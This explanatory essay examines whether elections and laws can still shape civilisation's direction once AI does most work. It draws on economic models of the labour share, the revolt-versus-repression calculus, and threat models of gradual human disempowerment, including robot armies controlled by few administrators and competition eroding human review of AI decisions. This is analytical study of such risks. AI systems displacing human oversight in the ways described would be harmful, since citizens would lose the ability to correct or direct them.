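# Can human politics shape the long-run future once AI holds most economic power?

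## What it would mean for economic power to shift to AI

Political institutions are the rules and bodies people use to make binding collective decisions, such as elections, legislatures, courts, constitutions and treaties. Wherever these institutions exist, the people living under them have also done nearly all the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) may end this, and economists and AI researchers disagree about what would follow. Some expect votes and laws to keep shaping society much as they do now. Others expect them to lose their influence over civilisation's long-run direction, even if nobody abolishes them.

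Some decades from now, a country might have free elections, honest courts and a parliament that can pass any law it could pass today, while AI systems run the factories, write the software, keep the accounts and do most of the ministries' work. Its citizens might live partly on wages and more on dividends and public payments. If a majority of them came to want something different from what the economy was producing, such as an end to the spread of data centres over farmland, could they get it?

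The parliament certainly has formal power, the legal right to decide. Its effective power, the ability to get its decisions carried out, is less certain. Until now, legislatures have been helped by the leverage of the people they represent, who can make an organisation pay attention by withholding something it needs. Workers can strike, taxpayers can leave, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. Citizens of the imagined country keep the vote but lose most of this other leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between explicit control, through votes and consumer choice, and the implicit influence people have because firms and states cannot run without them. It argues that implicit influence is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence". The title refers to the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces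 people, without any AI revolt. The main point in dispute is whether explicit control can last once implicit influence has gone.

Politics might achieve three quite different things in such a country, and people can easily argue about different ones without noticing. The least demanding is to keep people materially secure, with food, housing and medical care whatever their labour is worth. A harder one is to keep the ability to change course, so that a later majority can undo an earlier one's mistakes. The hardest is to choose the long-run direction, meaning what a civilisation spends its resources on over centuries.

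Achieving the first does not guarantee the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but can no longer direct the economy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider disempowerment permanent when humanity loses both its influence over the long-term trajectory and any realistic means of restoring it, and they add that this could happen amid material prosperity. The second condition matters a good deal because a society that can no longer change course depends on its earlier choices having been good. A society that drifts for fifty years without choosing a direction has lost fairly little if it can still change course.

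People in this debate are often answering different questions. Those who argue that taxes and property will keep people comfortable are talking mostly about security, while those who argue that competition will decide what civilisation becomes are talking about direction, so both could be right about the same country.

### Output, wages and a tax

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to the figures Kulveit and colleagues use. Suppose an economy starts with that labour share and an output of 100, and AI then multiplies output by ten while the labour share falls to 10%.

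| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 900 |
| Yield of a 30% tax on the other income | 12 | 270 |

Wages have risen by two thirds, so workers as a group can buy more than before, but the share of the economy that goes to wages has fallen from most of it to a tenth. The remaining 900 goes to the owners of the machines, the land and the companies, who are individuals, firms and perhaps the state. In this sense, "economic power shifts to AI" is shorthand, since the machines do the producing but the owners receive the income. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and they allow that some systems may in effect own themselves.

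A 30% tax on the 900 would raise 270. If this were shared among the public, their income, including wages, would be 370, more than six times what they earned at the start. This economy could afford material security at a tax rate that would seem ordinary today.

The legislature would still formally decide that tax, but the government would depend much less on wage earners for revenue. If it taxes all income at 30%, it collects 30 at the start, including 18 from wages, and 300 afterwards, including 30 from wages. Wage earners who stopped cooperating could have cost it three fifths of its revenue at the start but only a tenth afterwards, while the owners who receive the other 900 of income could cost it nine tenths. How much this matters depends on who the owners are. If every citizen held an equal stake in the machines, the public would have a new source of leverage to replace the old one.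 If a few firms owned them, the other 270 in revenue would depend each year on a vote that those firms had strong reason and ample means to influence.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, and this is a standard result. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on how readily AI can substitute for workers. The labour share begins to fall at a fairly low degree of substitutability, but wages fall only past a higher one. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total output. With the model's baseline numbers, 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, and cuts the labour share by about 1%. The example above follows the same pattern on a much larger scale.

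### Why the labour share could approach zero

The labour share might fall even further than 10%. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) derives from two premises that it goes to zero. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines. The second is that the supply of computing keeps growing without bound.

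The argument then depends on the distinction between bottleneck and accessory work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price climbs without limit. Restrepo's examples include energy, food, logistics, science, decision making, national security and policing. The economy can keep growing without an expansion of accessory work, such as crafts, fine dining and possibly the work of judges and civic organisations.

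Under the two premises, machines end up working on every bottleneck task, though people may keep working on them too. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing power grows, so if people alone did some bottleneck task, its output would stop growing and hold back everything else. It therefore makes sense to put machines on that task as well, even though this may seem to clash with the principle of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best.

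From there the result is short. Let Q be the economy's computing, H the computing it would take to replicate everything people do, and A the output that one unit of computing yields. If we set aside a complication about accessory work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

and wages come to A × H, because no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job. The labour share is therefore H/(Q + H). H stays put and Q keeps growing, so the share tends to zero. (A share of 10%, as in the example, is the point at which Q has reached nine times H.)

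Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and 10^54 for the computing that civilisation might eventually command. At the higher figure, eight billion brains come to about 10^28, which would leave people with roughly one part in 10^26 of the total. The estimates also suggest that this limit is far off, since Restrepo puts present capacity at 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison with brains is rough because a program may need much less computing than a brain does for the same job, and the theorem itself doesn't include a timescale.

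Economic power could shift to AI without total wages falling. Restrepo argues that a competitive economy must pay workers at least as much in total as they earned before AGI, because they could otherwise withdraw to a zone without it and earn that amount there. This argument fails if people and machines need the same finite resource, such as land or energy. It also applies only to total wages, so a particular group of workers may see its pay drop abruptly when machines can do its work.

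The formula also implies that workers' leverage would shrink by more than the labour share. A general strike today would stop far more than 60% of output, because factories and land produce little with nobody to work them. In Restrepo's limit, people's work is simply added to that of the machines. Restrepo writes that "if tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice." A general strike would then reduce output by roughly the strikers' own wages.

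Several things could keep the labour share up. The most familiar is that people prefer other people for some tasks. Restrepo replies that an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly could make up for the missing human touch with enough computing. On this view, care and hospitality may well stay human because replacing people there costs too much, but the pay would remain capped. The reply is convincing where the customer wants a result, such as a cured child, but less so where the customer wants a person as such, as an audience at a live performance may. If no amount of computing can replace people in some services, and people spend a steady part of their growing incomes on those services, then the first premise is false and the labour share need not vanish.

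Human work could instead become a scarce complement to AI, something AI makes more valuable but cannot supply. When machines make some things cheap, spending shifts towards the things they cannot make, which economists call the Baumol effect. If the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, this shift would drive machines' share of income towards zero. But in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), more tasks are automated as data accumulate, fast enough to outweigh the scarcity of human work, so production eventually relies entirely on capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can persist even as the last human-only tasks disappear, provided that AI or other capital makes the remaining human work productive enough. The two results are compatible because the second concerns the amount people earn, which can stay constant while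 its share of a growing total falls towards zero.

New kinds of human work might also appear as the old ones go, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles near 40% if no new tasks appear and near 60% if new tasks fully offset the automated ones. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the supply of tasks that need a human, and mathematics can't show which assumption is right.

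### Where the shift stands in late 2026

In late 2026, people still do most of the work in the economy. The clearest sign of change is in office jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, a shortfall of between 4% and 5%. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

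The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. (RAISE US is a workforce group backed by the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Amazon, according to Chalfant, in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*.) The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they cut it. Firms that experiment with AI may be the ones that were already growing, so the survey does not show that AI creates jobs, but it does make it hard to attribute the 1.5 million to AI alone. Even if AI explained all of it, job growth elsewhere has been several times larger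 than the white-collar decline.

Economists expect the labour share to fall slowly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 of them, along with AI specialists and others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the share to fall from 55.5% in 2025, by the survey's measure, to 50% by 2050. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for 2050 was 45% among economists and 40% among AI experts, both far above the 10% in the example. Economists expected the median household's real income to rise in either case, and to rise more with rapid progress, while the richest tenth's share of wealth rose from 71% to 80%.

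The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives the economists' reasons for expecting slow effects. Electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise measured productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. These are sensible reasons to doubt a collapse by 2050, but they have little bearing on 2100. Restrepo's theorem is about where the economy ends up, so the survey does not contradict it.

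The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AGI might arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

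These dates may be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. However, if a system met the definition but cost five times as much as a worker, few employers would have a reason to replace anyone. It might also be unable to do physical work such as laying pipe. The labour share could hold up for years after the milestone, until the price fell and robots improved.

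## The argument that states will stop needing their citizens

Once machines can do most work cheaply, a government could raise money, keep order and run its offices with little help from its citizens, so it would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues base their case about the state on this idea. Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil. In both arguments, the public may lose its influence even if every AI system does what the ministry or company using it intends.

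The argument starts from the claim that modern states serve their people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. If AI ends people's implicit influence, only votes will be left to restrain the state. AI also lets a state act more efficiently on any bad incentives it already has, such as an interest in watching its critics. The last and most disputed step is that votes will then fail to restrain the state.

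Drago and Laine describe the same thing in terms of motive. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can affect who stays in power. If AI ends the first motive, these organisations would have only the second reason to look after people.

### What citizens can withhold

A government funded by income tax collects more when its people earn more. This gives it a selfish reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts and let people start businesses. It also relies on their cooperation, since most people pay without anyone forcing them. If the profits of AI companies replace wages as the tax base, the government can keep its income without doing these things or having its people's cooperation. In the earlier example, the share of revenue from wage earners fell from three fifths to a tenth.

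Drago and Laine propose watching for this shift in where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take a rise towards those levels as a sign that the curse was setting in. Norway has largely avoided the oil curse, which suggests that the figure measures exposure to the danger rather than the harm itself. Drago and Laine still expect AI to be worse than oil. AI doesn't run out, so a government has no reason to prepare for life without it, and even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, while a state with advanced AI might not.

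Soldiers and police can refuse orders. When Romania's government tried to stop the revolution of December 1989 by force, the army sided with the demonstrators and only the secret police stayed loyal (Acemoglu and Robinson, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, 2006). A government that depends on human soldiers and police also has to be careful about harming their families and hometowns. Automated forces would remove both limits, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it begins.

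David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of Kulveit's, also discusses coups in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), an interview recorded in August 2025. If someone claimed on the radio today to be the new president, he says, people could call soldiers they know to find out whether the army was obeying him. If a handful of administrators controlled a robot army, nobody outside that group could check.

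*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents feel no loyalty and fear no punishment, so a regime can't control them the way it controls people, and meanwhile the number of idle and disaffected citizens grows. This is a good objection if governments fail to control their AI, but Kulveit and colleagues have in mind the case where governments succeed, and there it gives citizens little reassurance.

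Officials also have leverage, because they apply rules with some judgement and can delay, make exceptions, leak documents or resign. Machines would apply a rule as written, everywhere and at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret much of the law, until it becomes too complex for people to follow and reviewing a machine's decision requires another machine. Elected politicians would still sign the decisions, but they might have no independent way to judge them.

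Replacing officials with machines has a less clear effect on democracy than replacing soldiers. Officials also use their discretion to take bribes and obstruct elected governments, so a legislature whose instructions were followed exactly would have more effective power than any legislature has now. But that power would go to whoever instructs the machines, who could as easily be a president or a software supplier. Even if the legislature gave the instructions, it would have to understand what it was ordering.

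Some jobs will probably survive because customers want a person to do them. These jobs would provide an income but little leverage in a strike. Opponents of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, including managers of the state oil company, crippled the economy for two months from December 2002 because the government's money passed through the industry they ran. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement were able to use their trucks to occupy the capital for weeks. A strike by musicians or waiters would mostly inconvenience other citizens, and the state would still have its revenue and police. Carers and teachers might have more leverage, since voters would miss them badly, but it would depend on the vote. Drago and Laine doubt that even the income is safe. They write that parents may well want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has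 no incentive to fund the schools.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment in politics, as they do in the economy. Under relative disempowerment, elections continue and life may well improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but citizens have less and less say in what the state does. Few of them may mind, because the results are good. Under absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms and may struggle to meet basic needs as AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. The state might treat them as a threat to manage, or govern them by rules nobody can understand without a machine's help.

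A very rich state could support its people with a tiny share of its output, so it isn't obvious why a comfortable but powerless public would become destitute. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects a long period of comfort, which ends when growth makes some basic resource scarce again. By then, a family's acre of land might support millions of artificial minds, and leaving it to the family would start to look wasteful. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people would surely have secured part of the Earth by agreement before then, since space has so much more room. Duvenaud asked who the agreement would be with. A single authority could promise to leave people their land, much as a city government can protect a forest. Without one, growth happens piecemeal, and whoever lives next to the last bit of forest has a reason to take it.

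Duvenaud also conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't collect a small income forever. The prediction of absolute disempowerment therefore has much weaker support than that of relative disempowerment, which requires only that the public's influence shrink.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. Wiblin argued, and Duvenaud agreed, that liberal democracy spread around the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and shared power with them became richer and stronger. If so, competition between countries could also undo democracy once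 educated citizens no longer add to a country's strength.

Duvenaud's main example, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is eighteenth-century Prussia. Armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, so the state had to educate ordinary men to serve in them, although the elite disliked the idea. The example supports a link between military need and schooling, but it is weak evidence for a link with democracy, since Prussia had mass schooling long before it had anything like equal votes. Duvenaud also cites New Brunswick, Canada, which banned walking in the woods during a season of forest fires but let industry continue there. This fits the view that freedoms last longest where the economy depends on them, though a single emergency measure can't establish it.

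Acemoglu and Robinson argue instead that elites share power because the majority is dangerous, not because it is useful. In their model, a rich elite wants to pay no redistributive tax to a poorer majority. From time to time, for example in a war or a slump, the majority becomes able to revolt, and the elite can promise redistribution, use repression, or extend the vote. The majority has little reason to trust a promise, because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. The vote is more credible because it lets the majority set taxes in later years too. J. R. Stephens, a Chartist (one of the British campaigners for votes for working men), linked the vote to material welfare in 1839 when he called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question".

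The condition for revolt is simple. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the elite and μ the share of output that a revolt would destroy. If the majority stays quiet, it has 1 − θ of output. If it revolts, it takes everything that survives, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

θ > μ

Acemoglu and Robinson also use μ loosely to represent how hard it is to organise a revolt, so a high μ can mean either that a revolt would be very destructive or that it would be hard to organise.

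Suppose the elite is a tenth of the population and receives 55 of every 100 units of income, and that a revolt would destroy half of output. The majority has 45 and would have 50 after a revolt, so it gains by revolting. Suppose also that taxation wastes a share of output equal to half the square of the tax rate. If the majority could vote, it would choose a tax of 50%, which raises 50, wastes 12.5 and leaves 37.5 to share equally among everyone. The majority would then have about 56, more than it would get from revolt. If the elite instead promised the same tax, but had only a one in four chance of carrying it out, the majority would expect about 48 on average and would still prefer to revolt. The elite must therefore grant the vote or use force. Democracy would cut its income from 55 to about 31, a loss of 43%, so it will grant the vote only if repression would cost it at least that much.

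Automation changes both sides of the condition. It raises θ if the elite owns the machines, and automated policing raises μ. The table uses the 90% non-wage share from the earlier example, on the assumption that all of it goes to the elite.

| | Elite's share (θ) | Lost in a revolt (μ) | Majority's income if quiet | Majority's income after revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 55% | 50% | 45 | 50 | Yes |
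| Automated economy, same police | 90% | 50% | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Automated economy, stronger police | 90% | 80% | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Automated economy, nearly unbeatable police | 90% | 95% | 10 | 5 | No |

With the stronger police, a revolt would destroy far more than before automation, yet the majority would gain 10 from it instead of 5, because it now has so little to lose. The threat disappears only when μ exceeds θ. Drago and Laine expect this because they think states with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat and defeat an armed uprising with cheap drones. Their prediction is about policing and doesn't follow from the loss of jobs.

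Even a threat of revolt may not bring democracy, because the elite can repress the majority. An elite with 90% of income has much more to lose from majority rule. On the same assumption about waste, voters would choose a tax of about 89%, and the elite would lose 83% of its income. It would therefore prefer repression if that cost less, and automated police should make repression cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that elites grant democracy only at middling levels of inequality, because the majority has no reason to revolt when inequality is low and the elite prefers repression when it is very high. Automation with concentrated ownership would push a country towards very high inequality.

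Apolte (2010) objects in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* that the model derives a group's actions from the group's interests. Each person would rather let others take the risk, so a population may not revolt however much it would gain. The book does discuss this problem and how movements overcome it, for example by reserving land for those who take part. But its simple condition for revolt can't show how easily a government might stop people from organising. This matters for AI because AI surveillance could prevent a revolt at the planning stage, before anyone weighed θ against μ.

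The model is more encouraging for countries that already have the vote. If the majority could threaten revolt every year, it could demand what it wanted every year and wouldn't need elections. It wants the vote because its power to revolt is temporary. Many countries became democracies just after a war, when the citizens in the army had unusual power that they would lose when they went home. Democracy was valuable because it could outlast that power, so losing the power shouldn't automatically end democracy.

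Democracy lasts, in this account, because it is hard to overthrow. Parties and trade unions develop under it and have a reason to defend it, and the majority gains some control over the army. AI could weaken the unions and make control of the army depend on who holds the passwords. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) also find that very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy, because heavy taxes give the rich more to gain from a coup. They regard the threat of coups as unimportant in OECD countries. Nobody knows whether this would remain true if a small elite received 90% of income.

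### Why an electorate might let its power lapse

Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with a slower loss of democracy than a coup. This is the hardest part of their case to accept, because it assumes that voters would fail to protect themselves while they still could. While its work still mattered, a legally sovereign electorate could tax AI companies, forbid automated policing and reserve certain offices for people. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect American workers to receive about half of national income in 2050, so voters may have a generation in which they hold both the vote and considerable leverage.

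Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, culture and the state weaken one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Public attitudes then shift, partly because people increasingly get their news, advice and companionship from AI systems. The legislature relaxes its rules, and the company grows and has more to spend on further influence. No one needs to break a law or plan the outcome, and voters may welcome each change because it brings cheaper goods or better services. Remedies can also create new weaknesses. Public payments that replace wages, for example, give the state leverage over the people who receive them.

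Duvenaud expects voters to notice and be angry. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines them electing a series of candidates who promise to keep people in charge, then finding that none has a workable way to slow automation. Meanwhile, people who live on public payments would have little to do except campaign for a larger share. He argues that any government would feel forced to restrict protest if 30% or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day. Wiblin doubts that pressure from rival countries would be enough to make a government do this to a population that still had wealth and an interest in its rights. Duvenaud acknowledges that leaders might see the danger and coordinate early enough to avoid it.

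His biggest reason for hope is the public's own AI systems. Systems loyal to their users could warn them that their rights were eroding and help them organise. But a government has a motive to forbid AI that helps people organise against it, so citizens might get restricted versions while officials kept the full ones. Whether AI strengthens the electorate depends on whose instructions it follows, and the electorate can decide the rules on that while it still has influence.

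The argument from mutual reinforcement is weaker than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between the economy, culture and the state as neutral towards human interests. If so, they can carry good influence as well as bad. Voters can use the state to break up a company, and a popular movement can shame a company into changing its practices. The links explain how a loss of influence in one area could spread to the others, but not why losses should exceed gains.

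The decisive step in their account is the further claim that companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to replace people with AI, and that those who hold back will lose to those who don't. Drago and Laine rely less on this claim because they think established democratic institutions could still hold. They cite research on countries that discovered oil to argue that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, concludes that legislatures must pass such measures before governments lose their incentive to do so. That advice is sound only if a country can follow it without severe economic harm. If competition would ruin any country that taxed or restricted AI more than its rivals did, voters could keep all their current legal powers and still find them too damaging to use.

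## The argument that competition will decide the future, whatever voters want

A government can do exactly what its voters ask and still fail to give them what they want. Suppose a majority votes to require human checks on every important decision a machine makes in a firm or a ministry, and the government enforces the rule. A neighbouring country without this rule grows faster. Some decades later, the majority may have to choose between dropping the rule and living beside a much stronger rival. Drago and Laine worry that states will no longer need to listen to their citizens. In this argument the state does listen, but it faces pressure from other states, which more accountable government would not relieve.

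### Why competition matters more over centuries than over years

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a theory of this pressure as an academic in 2015. He called it military-economic adaptationism. It is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than people's choices do. Dafoe agrees with opponents of determinism that a new technology only opens a door, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

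The theory applies to any group that needs resources other groups could win from it, such as land, customers or capital. States are the main case, but firms face the same pressure. Groups compete through their ways of living, meaning a technology and the institutions that go with it. If one group adopts a way of living that makes it richer or stronger, the others can either copy it or gradually lose resources to that group. In both cases the more competitive way of living spreads, even if people dislike living under it.

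Competition can shape decisions without anyone losing a war, because people can see the danger coming. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. Similarly, a finance minister might drop a planned tax for fear that companies will leave, even though none has moved.

The theory also explains why determinism looks wrong in studies of individual decisions. Historians who do such studies find engineers or ministers with rival ideas who could have chosen differently, while scholars who compare centuries find steady trends that no one seems to have controlled. Dafoe thinks both are right about what they study. Wars are rare in any given place and year, but nearly every society faces one over several centuries, so a society can ignore its rivals for decades before it suffers for doing so.

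Dafoe's clearest example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until nobody knew how. This protected the status of the samurai and lasted about two centuries. Then in 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. The old order fell within about 15 years, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan was able to do without guns for so long because the sea protected it, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion much sooner.

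Two centuries is longer than any voter lives, so the example is less discouraging for ordinary politics than for hopes of choosing civilisation's long-run direction. Dafoe also says that few cases are this clear-cut, since societies often imitate richer ones out of admiration. He accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so on his theory countries today should have more room to choose than most past societies had, although a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a government into reform.

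### Futures that almost nobody would choose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* applies similar reasoning to a much more distant future. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This excludes compromises that leave everyone a little unhappy, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a market with rules.

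The main historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. When populations grew and fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether to adopt farming, and Assadi thinks most would have refused if they had. The definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future is good or bad. Farming eventually led to societies far richer than any band of foragers, but people who lived during its first several thousand years did not share in that wealth.

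Assadi cites earlier versions of the idea, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" and especially the work of the economist Robin Hanson. In one scenario, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves compete for work. The copies that spread are those that concentrate best or are most afraid of underperforming, and traits that earn nothing disappear. In Bostrom's extreme version, the minds are no longer conscious, because consciousness doesn't help them compete. In a scenario from Hanson's 1998 work, settlers spread through space without any common authority. Those who spend resources on anything except copying themselves and claiming territory lose ground to those who don't, until nearly everyone left wants little besides those two things.

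In both scenarios, competition changes what decision-makers value. This would be worse for politics than a series of bad decisions, because even if a later generation regained full control over its future, it might use that control to pursue goals that competition had already given it.

One objection is that modern countries do many uncompetitive things and survive. Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any clear competitive benefit. Assadi replies that two temporary conditions may explain this freedom. People now live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some waste, and technology changes so fast that the conditions of competition shift before any set of institutions can win. If growth and invention eventually slow down,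 competition will have time to eliminate the less competitive institutions.

This reply is reasonable about the very distant future but has little bearing on the next century. If AI speeds up invention, it should delay the sorting that Assadi describes. The more immediate danger is that one country pulls far ahead of the others.

### Three ways to stop it

Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could enforce a worldwide ban on a practice that gives its users an advantage. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last (the later discussion of durable institutions covers this). It could also become a tyranny, with no free country left for comparison.

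Strong coordination between separate states could have the same effect. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing without any outside authority. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day, and watched one another for cheating. Governments have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

States often fail to reach such agreements even when all would gain. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of a war. But the second country might refuse, because the first would then be stronger and might demand more. A treaty limiting AI would face a similar problem, because a country that cheated might gain enough of a lead to ignore the penalty.

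Better technology could make promises easier to trust. Countries might place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. As a reason for caution, Assadi also describes a 2015 programming contest that asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

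The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. A community that outsiders cannot conquer does not need to keep up with them. Until ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the people there could go on hunting and gathering no matter what farmers on the mainland did.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

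Assadi gives no estimates. For illustration, if each of the three conditions has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. To dismiss the possibility, a person therefore has to be quite confident about at least one condition, or fairly confident about all of them.

The bound holds only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. No world government exists today, coordination is patchy and few countries are safe from every attack, yet voters still get many policies that come at some economic cost. Partial coordination and moderately good defences may be enough to give voters partial control over the future.

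### When could a richer rival impose its ways?

Suppose two states start with equal output. One lets AI systems run its firms and ministries without human review and grows at 5% a year. The other requires human review and grows at 2%. The last column of the table shows what the slower state would have to spend to match the faster state's military budget, set at 3% of the faster state's output.

| Years | Faster state's output | Slower state's output | Ratio | Cost of matching the rival's military |
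|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 3% of output |
| 30 | 432 | 181 | 2.4 | 7% of output |
| 100 | 13,150 | 724 | 18 | 54% of output |

The slower state's output is seven times what it was, and its voters might be content with that if they could ignore other states. After 30 years, the state could still match its rival's forces by spending 7% of its output on defence, a share the United States sustained for much of the 1950s and 1960s. After 100 years, it could no longer match them in peacetime.

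A gap of this size has changed world politics before. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, so its output grew roughly seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's. Britain went from the margins of politics to a leading military position. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% today to 95%, enough to conquer the rest of the world. At the growth rates in the example, with every other country growing at 2%, that would take about 160 years.

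But a richer state can't always conquer a poorer one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, a larger gap than the one in the example after a century, yet South Korea has not been able to impose its ways on the North. North Korea has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul, so it can deter an attack even if it would lose the war. A slower-growing state with a good deterrent could likewise keep human review for a very long time.

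The deterrent has to keep working, though. Assadi points out that if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others with its own. The faster-growing state would probably make such a discovery first. It could also apply pressure without an army. If the slower state relied on it for chips and medicines, it could refuse to sell them unless the slower state dropped human review. Companies and skilled workers might also leave the slower state. Size and self-sufficiency would therefore protect the slower state almost as much as weapons would.

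The example also assumes that human review lowers growth forever, and its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. Review might instead delay each new technology by five years, after which the cautious state copies what has succeeded elsewhere. Both states would then grow at 5%, and the less cautious one would stay about 28% richer. An advantage of that size would rarely be enough to conquer another country. Review might even make up for the lost output by catching expensive mistakes.

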